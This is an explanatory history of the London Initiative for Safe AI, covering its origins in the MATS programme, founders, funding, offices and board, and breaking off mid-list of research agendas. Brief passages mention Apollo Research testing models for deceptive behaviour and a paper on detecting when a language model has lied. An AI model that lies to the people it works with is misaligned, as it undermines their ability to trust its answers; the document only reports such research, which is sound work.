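# The founding and early history of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)

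## How LISA grew out of the MATS programme in London

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a shared office and research centre in London for people who work on AI safety, which is research and policy work intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It opened in September 2023. Small organisations work there, training programmes bring in groups of participants for weeks or months, and LISA also admits individual researchers, whom it calls residents. It provides desks, meals and meeting rooms, and helps with practical matters such as immigration. The company that runs it became a registered charity in January 2025.

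In their public announcement of the centre, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues named five groups that worked from the first office. Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour. Leap Labs, a small company, develops methods for finding out what an AI model has learned. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety and had more than 2,000 graduates at the time, according to a testimonial that LISA published. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a several-week course in machine learning engineering for AI safety. The fifth group came from MATS, a research training programme based mainly in Berkeley, California, and LISA's history starts with that programme.

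### MATS and its London extension

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs new AI safety researchers, the "scholars", with experienced mentors. "ML" is machine learning, and "alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The programme was earlier called SERI MATS because it was run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS received 461 applications for its fourth round, in summer 2023, and took 69 people into a month of remote training. Sixty of these scholars, most of them in an office in Berkeley, then did research under 15 mentors from 10 July to 1 September.

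Scholars could apply for a four-month extension. MATS expected them to turn their projects into publications, usually their first, and to gradually rely less on their mentors. Admission depended mainly on the mentor's endorsement, the mark for a written research plan, and whether the scholar had won outside funding. MATS accepted 25 of that year's 33 applicants. Sixteen went to LISA, two stayed in Berkeley and seven worked remotely.

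In its call for the following winter's programme, MATS described the extension as "in London by default". Fox and colleagues wrote that this was because British immigration requirements were more favourable than American ones, but they did not explain the rules. A foreign scholar who had spent the summer in Berkeley would have needed permission to stay in the United States for another four months. By comparison, when a prospective participant asked about visas for a six-week course in London, ARENA replied that a tourist visa would probably be enough.

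This arrangement began about a year before LISA, and another organisation hosted it at first. In October 2022 the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The grant was for office space and operations support for MATS scholars who had started in Berkeley, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022). A second grant to Conjecture, of $245,000 in April 2023, paid for the London extension of the third MATS cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*.

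### The office that MATS and ARENA shared

The later LISA first becomes recognisable in the third cohort's extension, which the programme's staff called MATS 3.1. In April 2023 ARENA invited applications for its second course, to be held at the Moorgate WeWork, a serviced office building in the City of London. SERI MATS was already using the same offices, which ARENA presented as an advantage because people still learning the engineering would sit near people already doing research. Open Philanthropy recommended $223,569 for Conjecture to host the ARENA programme.

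The course ran from 22 May to 30 June. It covered neural networks, transformers (the design behind today's language models), reinforcement learning and the training of large models, and it ended with a project that participants chose themselves. Callum McDougall, who organised it, later wrote in a testimonial for LISA that "other alignment orgs", which he did not name, had worked in the same offices alongside the MATS 3.1 participants. In the early summer of 2023, then, a course, a group of mentored scholars and some small organisations were already sharing a floor, which is more or less what LISA would offer from September.

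McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) reported in *ARENA 2.0* that 15 of 16 respondents to the exit survey agreed they had left with more valuable connections in the field. They gave part of the credit to the many researchers around the office. But the survey had no comparison group, and participants also met teaching assistants, invited speakers and one another, so it is impossible to tell how much sharing the office contributed. Some of the benefit also went to the MATS scholars, many of whom wanted to study the ARENA material while the two groups were together.

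The same report is the best evidence from 2023 that LISA grew out of MATS. McDougall and O'Rourke published it on 26 September 2023, within weeks of the opening. They wrote that the second course had mixed with other researchers in the "MATS London office", and they thanked the "MATS London team". They said ARENA would now work with the London Initiative for Safe AI, which had obtained its own office space, and that a third course would again be held alongside the London MATS cohort. They also expected each desk to cost less than before. McDougall had a connection to LISA, whose advisory board he joined, but he was writing about where to hold his next course and had little reason to construct a founding story.

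### Incorporation, opening and announcement

The earliest founding date given for LISA is March 2023. It comes from *Ryan Kidd*, a profile of the MATS co-director on The Org, a website of company staff pages, which lists him as a co-founder of LISA from that month. No other source supports the date, and what the organisations wrote in April suggests that LISA was not yet operating. Open Philanthropy sent its April grant for the London scholars to Conjecture, and ARENA named SERI MATS as the other user of the Moorgate offices. When SERI MATS advertised its summer programme, it told applicants only that the autumn extension would be "likely in London". Kidd and others may have started planning LISA in March, but neither the company nor its office dates from then.

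The Charity Commission's register entry *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* dates the company to 19 June 2023, which was in the fifth week of the ARENA course. It is a company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for British non-profits, and has no shareholders. The founders now had an organisation that could rent an office, employ staff and receive grants in its own name. Earlier grants for the London scholars had gone to Conjecture.

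LISA says its office opened in September 2023, and the office's first users give the same month. The MATS extension began on 18 September, with 16 scholars at LISA, and McDougall and O'Rourke wrote about the new office space eight days later. *Summer 2023*, MATS's page about that year's cohort, also says that the MATS leadership co-founded LISA in September. None of these sources gives an exact date. ARENA was among the first groups at LISA but did not run a course there that autumn, as its third was due in January and February 2024.

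On 24 October 2023 the company changed its name to Safe AI London Ltd. The Charity Commission records the change, but neither it nor Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a commercial copy of the company register, gives the earlier name. McDougall and O'Rourke had already used the name "London Initiative for Safe AI" a month before the change. That is still the charity's working name, while Safe AI London Ltd is its legal name.

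The public announcement came last, in the winter of 2023–24. Fox and colleagues mentioned the UK government's AI Safety Institute in it, so they finished it no earlier than November 2023, when the government founded the institute. In a reply to a comment under a second copy of the post, the LISA team said they expected to move the office to the Old Street and Shoreditch area "in the coming months". According to Endole, the company gave up its registered address at the first office on 27 March 2024. LISA therefore very probably published the announcement between November 2023 and late March 2024, some two to six months after the opening. A date later in that range is more likely, because LISA wrote about its first six months of funding in the past tense in the accompanying funding application.

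By then LISA was already publicly known. Rocket's *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* (2023), published on 2 December, had described MATS scholars' work there. The founders had filled the first office through people they knew, and wrote that they had not yet advertised "beyond word of mouth".

### The founders, the staff and the advisory board

LISA has given two accounts of who founded it. In its funding application, it named three co-founders, Ryan Kidd, Christian Smith and Mike Brozowski. In the announcement, Fox and colleagues listed six team members and five advisers and wrote that everyone had "contributed significantly to the founding of LISA". The two accounts are compatible, since people can help found an organisation without being co-founders. The narrower account is more informative. MATS also calls Kidd and Smith co-founders of LISA, which is weak corroboration because they run MATS,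 but no rival claim has surfaced.

The application also sets out what each member of the team did and where most of them had come from.

| Team member | Role at LISA | Connection with MATS | Co-founder, according to LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Kidd | Non-executive director, unpaid | Co-director | Yes |
| Christian Smith | Non-executive director, unpaid | Co-director | Yes |
| Mike Brozowski | Operations director | Managed business operations in London | Yes |
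| James Fox | Research director and co-lead | None given | No |
| Joe Murray | Operations lead | Operations generalist in London | No |
| Nina Wolff-Ingham | Office manager | None given | No |

Four of the six, including all three co-founders, came from MATS. Kidd and Smith, both physicists by training, continued to direct MATS and sat on LISA's board without pay. Brozowski and Murray, who had done much the same work for MATS in London, ran the new office. Brozowski had earlier led operations at financial technology firms, and Murray had worked in product management. They seem to have moved to LISA rather than split their time. Henry Sleight wrote in a testimonial for LISA about the autumn extension that MATS had only one team member left in London. If that is right, LISA took over most of MATS's London operation, including its staff. Wolff-Ingham came from hospitality and event management.

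Fox's role in the founding is less clear. He was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Oxford on technical AI safety, and he set the centre's research priorities while Brozowski handled its operations. According to Endole (which lists Brozowski as Michal Brzozowski), Fox was also a director of the company until July 2024, alongside the three co-founders. None of them held a more senior position. However, LISA did not call him a co-founder in the application, and Endole's summary gives no date for his appointment, so it is unclear whether he was there in June 2023 or joined once the plan was under way. The evidence supports little more than calling him a co-leader from the first months.

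The advisory board consisted of people from the groups that already had desks. Marius Hobbhahn came from Apollo Research, Jessica Rumbelow from Leap Labs, McDougall from ARENA and Sleight from MATS. The fifth member, Jamie Bernardi, presumably came from the remaining group, BlueDot Impact, although Will Saunter gave BlueDot's testimonial for LISA. The board decided on membership applications together with Fox and Brozowski, so the first occupants had a say in who joined them.

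## The founders' case for a London centre, and the doubts about it

MATS says LISA was founded because MATS's leaders wanted a dedicated space in London for AI safety researchers and organisations, where MATS scholars could also continue their projects. In the announcement, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues went further and argued that London suited AI safety research unusually well but lacked places for researchers to work together. They also thought that many people were getting stuck between finishing their training and doing productive research, and that a shared centre could help them.

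### Why London

The argument for the city has six premises:

- London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area with offices of all the major AI labs, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
- Many researchers and software engineers there wanted to work on AI safety but could not or would not move to the Bay Area, because of visas, partners, family or culture.
- The British government cared about the subject. It had hosted the first AI safety summit, founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and made immigration easier for researchers.
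- Researchers visiting from America, Europe or elsewhere in Britain could easily use London as a base.
- MATS already brought regular cohorts to the city.
- Few people had invested in shared infrastructure for the field.

Part of the premise about the labs was very new. OpenAI (2023) announced its London office, its first outside the United States, on 28 June 2023, nine days after the founders incorporated their company. The premise has since become stronger. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on a lease of 88,500 square feet in King's Cross, reported that OpenAI wants London to be its largest research hub outside the US.

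Fox and colleagues did not say how many people wanted to do this work but could not move. Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit that supports students and professionals who want socially useful careers, took a similar view of the city at about the same time, calling it Europe's largest hub for AI talent, though it too was recruiting there.

Some of the other reasons given for a London centre explain less than they seem to. The summit and AISI cannot be why the founders started the office, because both came after it opened. The government had, however, already set up AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, by then. The founders themselves were responsible for the presence of MATS.

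There was only a little infrastructure. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $445,000 for Arcadia Impact, under its earlier name, according to Good Ventures' *London Effective Altruism Hub* (2022). The money was for student groups and a London coworking space for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The grants to Conjecture had also paid for office space.

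### The gap after training

Fox and colleagues described an AI safety career as a series of phases, with the critical bottleneck between the third and the fourth, when a trained person has to become a productive researcher. Strong people were finishing MATS or a relevant doctorate and finding few jobs. Those who carried on alone got less done, because they had nobody to encourage them or challenge their ideas. People who wanted to start an organisation had trouble finding co-founders and early staff, and lost research time to paperwork.

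Fox and colleagues based their case on the view that AI safety was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet share a framework or agree on which approaches are promising. They concluded that people should try many approaches, and that universities could not do all of this work while AI was advancing so fast. They wanted new kinds of institution alongside universities, such as Constellation and FAR Labs, two shared research offices in Berkeley.

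The office was meant to make researchers less isolated. They could find someone there to help install software or to spend ten minutes looking for the flaw in a new idea. They could also discuss sensitive research more freely than in an ordinary coworking space. Talks and workshops would give small organisations visibility they could not easily get by themselves. LISA had already hosted speakers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

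Fiscal sponsorship meant that LISA would receive and administer grants for new groups, which often cannot accept a grant until they have set up a company or charity. A group could then start its research before dealing with its legal form. Fox and colleagues described this service as "upcoming" in the announcement.

LISA planned year-long research fellowships for people without jobs who had already done good work in MATS, a doctorate or something similar. The fellowships would be the first thing cut if money ran short. In its funding application, LISA offered donors three budgets. The smallest covered staff and a basic office, the middle one added subsidised desks for individuals and new organisations, and only the largest included fellowships, for ten people.

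Hosted programmes such as MATS and ARENA would bring in new people, mentors and ideas. But they fit the argument awkwardly, because they train more researchers when the stated problem is that trained researchers have nowhere to go. They ease the bottleneck only if the office, the fellowships or outside employers can then take on their graduates.

LISA grouped all this into four outputs: a good research environment, stability and recognition for individuals and new organisations, a leading London centre, and better and more varied thinking among newcomers. It drew a diagram of its theory of change, or how these outputs were supposed to make advanced AI safer.

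### Whether AISI made LISA redundant

Fox and colleagues raised three doubts about their own plan. One was that AISI left LISA with nothing to do, which they dismissed as a "misconception". They said AISI concentrated on evaluating the most advanced models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research. They also pointed out that LISA housed Apollo Research, a partner of AISI.

AISI's founding plan does not support such a clean division. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI had three core functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving "foundational AI safety research" and exchanging information. It would do fundamental research in promising directions that others had underexplored, which is close to the gap LISA wanted to fill. The division does not fit LISA either, since Apollo's work was testing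 advanced models.

A better answer, which Fox and colleagues gave only in part, is that AISI's functions did not include finding desks for independent researchers or helping new organisations through their first year. LISA was therefore not redundant as an office, even if AISI worked on the same questions as LISA's residents.

The research overlap has grown since. In 2025 the AI Security Institute, as AISI is now called, launched a fund for alignment research with other governments, companies and philanthropists. The fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. It competes with LISA's planned fellowships more than with its office space, because a grant pays for a researcher's time but does not provide colleagues nearby.

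### Industry jobs and disappointing residents

Another doubt was whether the best researchers would come. If a handful of researchers produce most of the valuable results (a "power law", in the founders' phrase), the AI companies might hire that handful and leave LISA with everyone else. Fox and colleagues replied that they would count a resident's move to a safety job in industry as a success. They added that the best researchers also had good offers outside AI safety, so an attractive place to work mattered, and that companies did not support many of the research agendas LISA wanted to see explored.

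The point about neglected agendas is a good answer, because even a very talented researcher has a reason to be at LISA if no company will pay for their work. If nobody yet knows which approaches will work, it is hard for a sceptic to argue that companies ignore those agendas because they are unpromising.

Counting departures as successes is also reasonable, but it makes LISA a stop on the way to a job, and its value then depends on whether residents would have got those jobs without it. The remark about attractiveness mostly restates the plan. Fox and colleagues cited the quality of their current residents as a sign of unmet demand, but those residents had come by word of mouth. Their quality is weak evidence that LISA would attract researchers outside the founders' circle who could take a company salary instead.

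The remaining doubt was that residents and organisations might do less well than hoped. Fox and colleagues said they expected some agendas to fail. Their main reply was that if LISA supported many agendas that could fail for different reasons, one mistaken idea would not cause them all to fail. This diversification does less to reduce the risk of choosing the wrong people. To address that, those judging applications would draw on their experience with MATS and on references from mentors, supervisors or employers.

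That selection method conflicts with two other parts of the plan. Judges and references from one network will tend to favour people that network already knows, which makes real diversity harder to achieve. LISA also intended to admit mainly people with a record of good research or a convincing reference, but the people at the bottleneck are still trying to build such a record. MATS scholars' mentors could vouch for them, but someone who had trained alone would have found it harder to get a reference.

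Fox and colleagues also promised regular reviews. If LISA could afford fellows, they would meet the research director every two weeks and report on their progress every three months. Ordinary residents would have "routine" evaluation, but Fox and colleagues did not say what they would measure or what would happen to someone who did badly, so their reply to the doubt describes only good intentions.

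### What readers of the announcement questioned

LISA published the announcement on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. One EA Forum reader objected to the theory of change, saying that its diagram had no dates and did not show who would do what, and that its many stages left room for delay while AI was moving quickly. The reader thought it worse that the last stages relied on a single channel, so one blockage could stop everything. The reader suggested a critical path plan like the one NASA used for Apollo, with more than one route to the goal, and offered introductions to defence and security bodies.

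LISA did not reply to this comment in the thread. The reader had a good case about dates, because Fox and colleagues listed aims for the next two years, such as becoming a "premier" research centre and seeing alumni in key positions, but set no numerical targets or interim deadlines for checking progress.

The objection about a single channel is partly right. The plan could be useful in more than one way, since residents might make discoveries and alumni might take their skills into companies, universities and government. But for AI to become safer, the organisations that build or regulate it have to act on the research, and the founders wrote little about how that would happen. Supporting many agendas does not reduce the risk that these organisations fail to act, if all the agendas depend on them.

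Another reader liked the proposal, particularly the prospect of holding policy meetings in one place instead of travelling between four or five in a day. This reader thought LISA planned a split of 70% technical and 30% non-technical work, and suggested more room for legal and political researchers if LISA wanted to reach policy-makers. LISA replied that there was "no rigid split", that residents could bring visitors and that its next location would suit policy experts.

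This settled the practical questions but included no promise of more places for policy researchers. Fox and colleagues had described the people judging applications as having "diverse technical AI safety expertise", which suggests that policy applicants might have found it harder to get in. LISA did later make some room for them. A fellowship that works from its office accepts projects in governance and policy as well as technical safety, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

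### The comparison with Arcadia's office

Fox and colleagues argued for the centre partly on the grounds that no other office in London hosted only AI safety professionals. The most obvious possible exception was Arcadia Impact's coworking space. According to Arcadia Impact's *LEAH Coworking Space*, the space opened in 2022, moved to an office near Farringdon station in May 2023 and had 25 desks. Its users worked on animal welfare, global health, forecasting and biosecurity as well as AI safety, and students made about a fifth of the visits.

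A commenter on the post announcing Arcadia Impact's new name asked when to recommend Arcadia's office and when to recommend LISA's. Arcadia answered that most of its users came as individuals, whereas LISA hosted organisations and training programmes. Its own events were for students and young professionals new to AI safety, while LISA was more for people already doing research. Arcadia expected the two offices to accept some of the same people, and a few had signed up to both. It had no official connection with LISA, although it ran a careers project called Safe AI London, which was also LISA's legal name.

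So the claim holds against Arcadia, the nearest rival, but only because of the words "only" and "professionals". An AI safety researcher in London in 2023 could also apply to Arcadia, but it did not offer a shared office where everyone, including whole organisations, worked on AI safety.

Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, also thought that London needed a shared space for AI safety. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, he called LISA the "only real candidate" he knew of. LISA chose which testimonials to publish and had reason to pick favourable ones. Arcadia had no such reason to flatter LISA, and its account of the differences supports the same conclusion.

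Arcadia's surveys are also some of the better evidence for shared offices. Its users estimated that they gained 6.3 productive hours a week from the space, and 57 users put the figure at 6.8 in June 2024. They also mentioned useful introductions and one part-time job. These are users' own guesses, and Arcadia called the measure noisy. If the estimates are roughly right, they support LISA's case that shared offices help, but they also suggest that a mixed office can provide at least some of the benefit.

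### How the mission changed

LISA has described its purpose in several ways, and the differences matter because they imply different organisations.

| Where the wording appears | What LISA was to do | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| EA Forum copy of the announcement, and funding application | Build a home for research by "incubating" | Individual researchers and small organisations |
| LessWrong copy, as it now stands | "Accommodate", with resources, community and support | Professional AI safety projects |
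| Charitable objects | Advance education in AI safety, and protect public safety and health | The public |

Incubating an organisation means helping to create it with money, advice and legal support, while accommodating a project mainly means housing it. Accommodating projects is a more modest promise and closer to what LISA already had, an office. LISA seems to have changed the LessWrong text after its first months, since Fox and colleagues mention later arrivals in it, such as LASR Labs, a research programme that Arcadia ran. But the text still lists LISA among "incubators".

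English law requires a charity to serve the public, so LISA could now help researchers only as a means to that end. The Charity Commission records that LISA's charitable objects allow it to advance education by supporting and conducting research, publishing useful results and contributing to public debate. They also include contributing to the safe "development, use, governance, and regulation of AI". This gives policy work a firmer place than it had in the announcement, at least on paper.

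LISA kept using some of its older wording alongside the new. In a later strategy document, it gave its mission as advancing AI safety "for the public benefit by supporting education and research", and a few paragraphs later used the sentence about accommodating professional projects. Its members' website still has the original line about empowering individual researchers and small organisations.

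LISA's main activity changed much less than the descriptions of it. When LISA advertised for a chief executive after becoming a charity, it put education and public benefit first but called the coworking space its "primary project". Incubation also continued. One of the programmes in the office, Catalyze Impact, helps people start AI safety organisations.

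## The first office, the move to Shoreditch and the money

### From Commercial Road to Holywell Row

The coworking space at the centre of LISA's work has had two locations, and the first was almost certainly not in Shoreditch. According to Endole, the company's registered address until March 2024 was "Lisa, Techspace, 38-40 Commercial Road". Techspace rents out serviced offices, and this building is near Aldgate, just east of the City of London. The address is good evidence that the coworking space was there, because it lists LISA by name as a tenant. It is not proof, because a British company needs a registered address only for official letters and can use its accountant's.

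The comments under the announcement fit this. One reader wondered whether the office had the same postcode as the registered address. James Fox replied for LISA that it would probably move to the Old Street and Shoreditch area, so it cannot have been there already.

Fox said LISA moved because the new area was near the technology companies' offices at King's Cross and the stations for Cambridge and the continent (King's Cross and St Pancras), Oxford (Paddington) and many other places (Liverpool Street). In the announcement, Fox and colleagues also cited members' growing needs and LISA's wish for a larger office.

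The need for space is the more convincing of the two reasons. The old office was a few minutes' walk from Aldgate East, where Underground trains run directly to Liverpool Street, King's Cross and Paddington, and the new one is less than a mile away. Shoreditch was slightly better placed, but that alone would hardly have justified moving a research centre.

The new office was at 25 Holywell Row, between Old Street and Liverpool Street stations. The Charity Commission lists this as the charity's contact address. The exact date of the move is not public, but by February 2025 LISA was advertising a job based at Old Street. The move most likely happened in spring 2024, because LISA changed its registered address on 27 March 2024 and Open Philanthropy made a grant for a London coworking space around then. But LISA could have changed its registered address some weeks before or after it moved.

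LISA's registered address moved to 24 Old Bond Street in Mayfair, not to Holywell Row. Endole still listed the Mayfair address in the autumn of 2025, well after LISA had settled in Shoreditch. Nothing suggests that any researchers worked in Mayfair.

### What members got and what they paid

LISA offered four kinds of membership: affiliate, visiting, resident and organisation. Affiliates could come to talks, workshops and other events. Residents could also use a private or open-plan desk with a monitor at any hour, eat lunch and dinner there, and book meeting rooms and phone booths. LISA helped them with immigration, accommodation and paperwork, and organised social events. It was also preparing to act as an "employer of record", formally employing people on behalf of groups that could not easily do so themselves.

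Fox expected many applications from researchers making short visits from America or Europe, and from British experts who wanted a desk once or twice a week.

A limited number of short-term visitors could work at LISA for free. Long-term residents paid "varying rates depending on their circumstances", and Fox and colleagues invited people who could not afford the fee to get in touch anyway. They published no prices. Charging case by case suits a field where some researchers have company salaries and others live on small grants, but it means outsiders cannot tell how much of the office's costs its users paid. Fox and colleagues said the fees were meant to cover costs, though LISA's requests to donors suggest that they covered only part of them.

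LISA later published a separate offer for training programmes to use the Old Street office. Each participant would have a workstation with a 32-inch monitor, fast internet and 24-hour access. The office had a pantry with breakfast food, fruit and drinks, and LISA promised regular lunchtime talks and a weekly breakfast club. The offer also included credits for meeting rooms and phone booths, presumably because these were in short supply.

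The offer to programmes did not mention lunches and dinners, which residents had been promised in the first office. LISA still provided both to its own staff in 2025. Programmes may have had to pay for meals separately.

### The budget for a year

In its funding application, LISA asked for at least twelve months of support and said longer commitments mattered because its members needed stability. It gave the costs in dollars, at $1.27 to the pound, although it would pay nearly all of them in pounds.

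The cheapest of LISA's three budgets, "Basic", came to $1.22 million a year, or about £960,000. It covered staff wages and minimal office functions for 120 researchers. LISA put this at about $10,000 per researcher, which is right only if all 120 places are taken. With 80 people in the office, the same budget would come to about $15,000 each. The 120 probably refers to the larger office LISA hoped to move to, since the application also mentions that plan.

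The "Core" budget was $2.28 million. The extra $1.06 million was for subsidised office space for individual researchers and new organisations. It is not obvious why this would cost nearly as much as running the whole office. One plausible explanation is that LISA expected members' fees to cover part of the cost under the Basic budget, and donors to replace many of those fees under Core. If so, a place at LISA cost closer to $19,000 a year than $10,000, and the lower figure was only the donors' share. LISA did not publish a breakdown but offered more detail on request.

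The full budget, which included research fellowships, was $3.74 million, or $1.46 million more than the Core budget. LISA said this was based on ten fellows at about $100,000 each, which explains about $1 million of the increase. The other $460,000 is too large to be a rounding error and might have been for recruitment, supervision, computing or a reserve.

### Who paid

Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants funded the first six months, according to LISA. Lightspeed Grants was a programme backed by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and co-founder of Skype. LISA did not say how much each gave. Open Philanthropy has published four grants to LISA up to March 2025.

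| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $237,000 | General support |
| Apparently March 2024, and no later than 9 May | £640,000 over two years | London coworking space |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | General support |

The four grants total about $3.4 million at the exchange rates used in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) and its earlier grant pages. Open Philanthropy dates the first grant to November 2023, which is slightly puzzling because the office had opened two months earlier. Lightspeed may have paid for the opening, Open Philanthropy may have promised the money before the recorded date, or some of its earlier funding for MATS in London may have helped.

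At first, the grants roughly covered Basic, the cheapest budget. If LISA spread the £640,000 evenly over two years and used the £563,600 within one, it had about £884,000 for the year from mid-2024. At the exchange rate LISA used, that was roughly $1.12 million, a little less than Basic. The March 2025 grant was more than twice the size of the previous one. If it was also meant to last a year, LISA then had about $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, which is close to Core. These comparisons are rough because Open Philanthropy did not say how long the money should last, and LISA would also have had income from fees and other donors.

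There is no sign that LISA got the money for its fellowships. Open Philanthropy gave its grants for general support or for the coworking space and mentioned no fellows. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it listed six programmes that used the office, all run by other organisations, and said the new chief executive would have "scope to develop new programmes". LISA could have paid a few researchers out of general support without announcing it, but a scheme for ten people at $100,000 each would have been its biggest expense after the office, and it would be odd to leave that out of the advert. The founders had said they would cut the fellowships first, and they probably did.

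LISA had also hoped for money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Tallinn and sometimes other donors to make. LISA does not appear in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists most of that year's recommended grants. The fund did recommend $289,000 for MATS, $74,000 for Catalyze Impact, one of the programmes in LISA's office, and $336,000 for another AI safety hub, the Singapore AI Safety Hub. LISA may not have applied that year. The list also does not cover the fund's 2024 round, which came sooner after LISA's request.

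Most of LISA's known income therefore came from a single grantmaker. When LISA advertised for a chief executive, it made "widening the donor base and developing revenue streams" part of the job. It wanted someone who had raised money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy or government programmes.

The first accounts also show how much LISA depended on the next grant. On 30 June 2024 the company had assets of £517,000 and liabilities of £214,000, leaving net assets of £303,000, according to Endole. It had only about £26,000 in the bank, enough for ten days at the rate of the Basic budget.

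This was less alarming than it sounds, because Open Philanthropy awarded the £563,600 grant the following month. The remaining assets may also have included grant money that LISA was still owed, as well as equipment or a deposit on the office. The accounts also list five employees. LISA still had five full-time staff in early 2025, so a very small team was running a fairly large office.

### A new board and a first chief executive

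In the first year, LISA's board consisted of its three co-founders and Fox. Smith, Brozowski and Fox resigned as directors on 25 July 2024, according to Endole, which still includes Brozowski and Fox in its list of people but also records their resignations. On the same day, the company adopted new articles of association, which set out how it must be run.

The timing suggests that LISA was preparing to become a charity. In England, the directors of a charitable company are its trustees, and trustees normally cannot also be paid employees of the charity. Unless LISA obtained special permission, Brozowski and Fox had to choose between their jobs and their board seats, and they kept their jobs. This rule does not explain why Smith, who was unpaid, also left, but his departure made room for a board with fewer people from MATS.

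The company amended its articles again in January 2025, and the Charity Commission registered it as a charity on 14 January, nearly six months after the change of board. It lists five trustees from that period:

- Charles Ciumei KC, the chair (the letters stand for King's Counsel, a senior rank of barrister)
- David Norman
- Andrew Sutton
- Adam Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR AI
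- Ryan Kidd, the only co-founder still on the board.

The Charity Commission does not give appointment dates for these five, but Endole records changes to Gleave's details in September 2024 and to Sutton's in November, so both had joined before LISA became a charity. Connor Campbell became the sixth trustee on 19 March 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*.

The founders no longer had a majority on the board, but not all of its members were outsiders. Gleave had given a talk at LISA in its first months, and his organisation was one of the partners the founders wanted to work with more closely. Kidd still ran MATS, whose scholars used the office, so he had an interest on both sides whenever the trustees discussed what MATS should pay or how many desks it should have. Charities can handle such conflicts by asking the trustee to leave the discussion, and a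 board with four other members could do this far more easily than the old one.

LISA then advertised for a chief executive to run the charity under the new board. The chief executive would lead the staff, raise money, coordinate admissions and report to the trustees. The salary was £95,000 to £125,000, or more for an exceptional candidate. The deadline was 24 February 2025, or 28 February in LISA's own copy of the advert.

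In the comments under the LessWrong copy, LISA said that it had never had a chief executive and that Brozowski and Fox were still leading it. A reader asked why LISA now wanted a chief executive if a group had been running it. The advert suggests that trustees who met only occasionally needed one person to answer to them, and that neither of the two directors, who divided research and operations between them, was the obvious person to find new donors. LISA also wanted the new chief executive to develop its "future vision", which had until then been the founders' job.

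La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026) reported that Krzysztof Bar held the post by December 2026. It did not give his appointment date, so it is unclear whether he was the person LISA hired in 2025.

### The lease at King's Cross

Bar was commenting on a third office, much larger than LISA had earlier planned. LISA has agreed to rent 82,000 square feet at Tribeca, a campus for science and technology companies that BlackRock and the developer Reef + Partners are building at King's Cross. LISA will occupy six floors of a building there called The Reflector and expects to move in during 2027. La Vie Zine, whose article appears to come from the property news site Bisnow, quoted Bar as saying that LISA "has already outgrown its current space". Bar also wanted room for organisations that do not exist yet, which is similar to the founders' plan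 to incubate new groups.

Fox had recommended Shoreditch partly because it was near the technology offices at King's Cross, where LISA will now have its own space. It will be almost as large as the 88,500 square feet OpenAI has leased there.

Neither the rent nor the source of the money is public. Even at £50 a square foot, which would be cheap for a new building in central London, the rent would be £4.1 million a year. That is more than three times the largest grant LISA is known to have received by March 2025, so LISA must be counting on much larger donations, rent from the organisations that move in, or both.

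## What the first residents did, and how much was due to LISA

LISA had been open for only a few months when it first asked donors for a year of funding. In its application, it claimed a track record of five research papers, contributions to six research agendas, and residents who had left for safety jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. People who used the office did achieve these things, but they had done much of the work before it opened.

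### Five papers from the first weeks

LISA listed five papers with authors "primarily working from the LISA offices". All five first appeared online between 1 September and 6 October 2023:

- *Taken out of context* (1 September) found that a language model could read a description of how a fictional chatbot behaves and later behave that way itself, without having seen any examples.
- *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (15 September) used small additional networks to split a model's internal activity into parts that were easier to interpret than those other methods produced.
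- *The Reversal Curse* (21 September) found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.
- *How to Catch an AI Liar* (26 September) found that a simple detector could often tell whether a model had just lied from its answers to a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions.
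- *Copy Suppression* (6 October) explained most of what one small component of the language model GPT-2 Small does, which is to make the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text.

The MATS scholars began their extension at LISA on 18 September. Two of the papers were already out, and the last followed less than three weeks later. Research like this usually takes months, so the authors must have done nearly all of it elsewhere. They may have finished some experiments at LISA, or revised the papers there afterwards.

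LISA accurately described where the authors worked, but did not say where they did the research. It introduced its list of achievements with "In that time", meaning since September 2023, so a donor who did not check the dates would have given the office too much credit.

The papers are better evidence of who came to LISA than of how LISA affected their work. Within weeks of opening, it had researchers whose work others wanted to build on. By autumn 2024, ARENA was teaching sparse autoencoders as part of its standard course. Some of the researchers also helped other people in the office directly. Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR AI, said in a visitor testimonial for LISA that he had asked Arthur Conmy, a co-author of *Copy Suppression*, about a paper Miller was following up, and had discussed autoencoders with Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the paper on them.

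### Research agendas and jobs

LISA wrote that residents had "helped develop" six agendas during the MATS extension. Two of them, sparse autoencoders and situational awareness (what a model knows about itself and its circumstances), were the subjects of papers on the same list, so LISA counted some of the work twice. The other four were:

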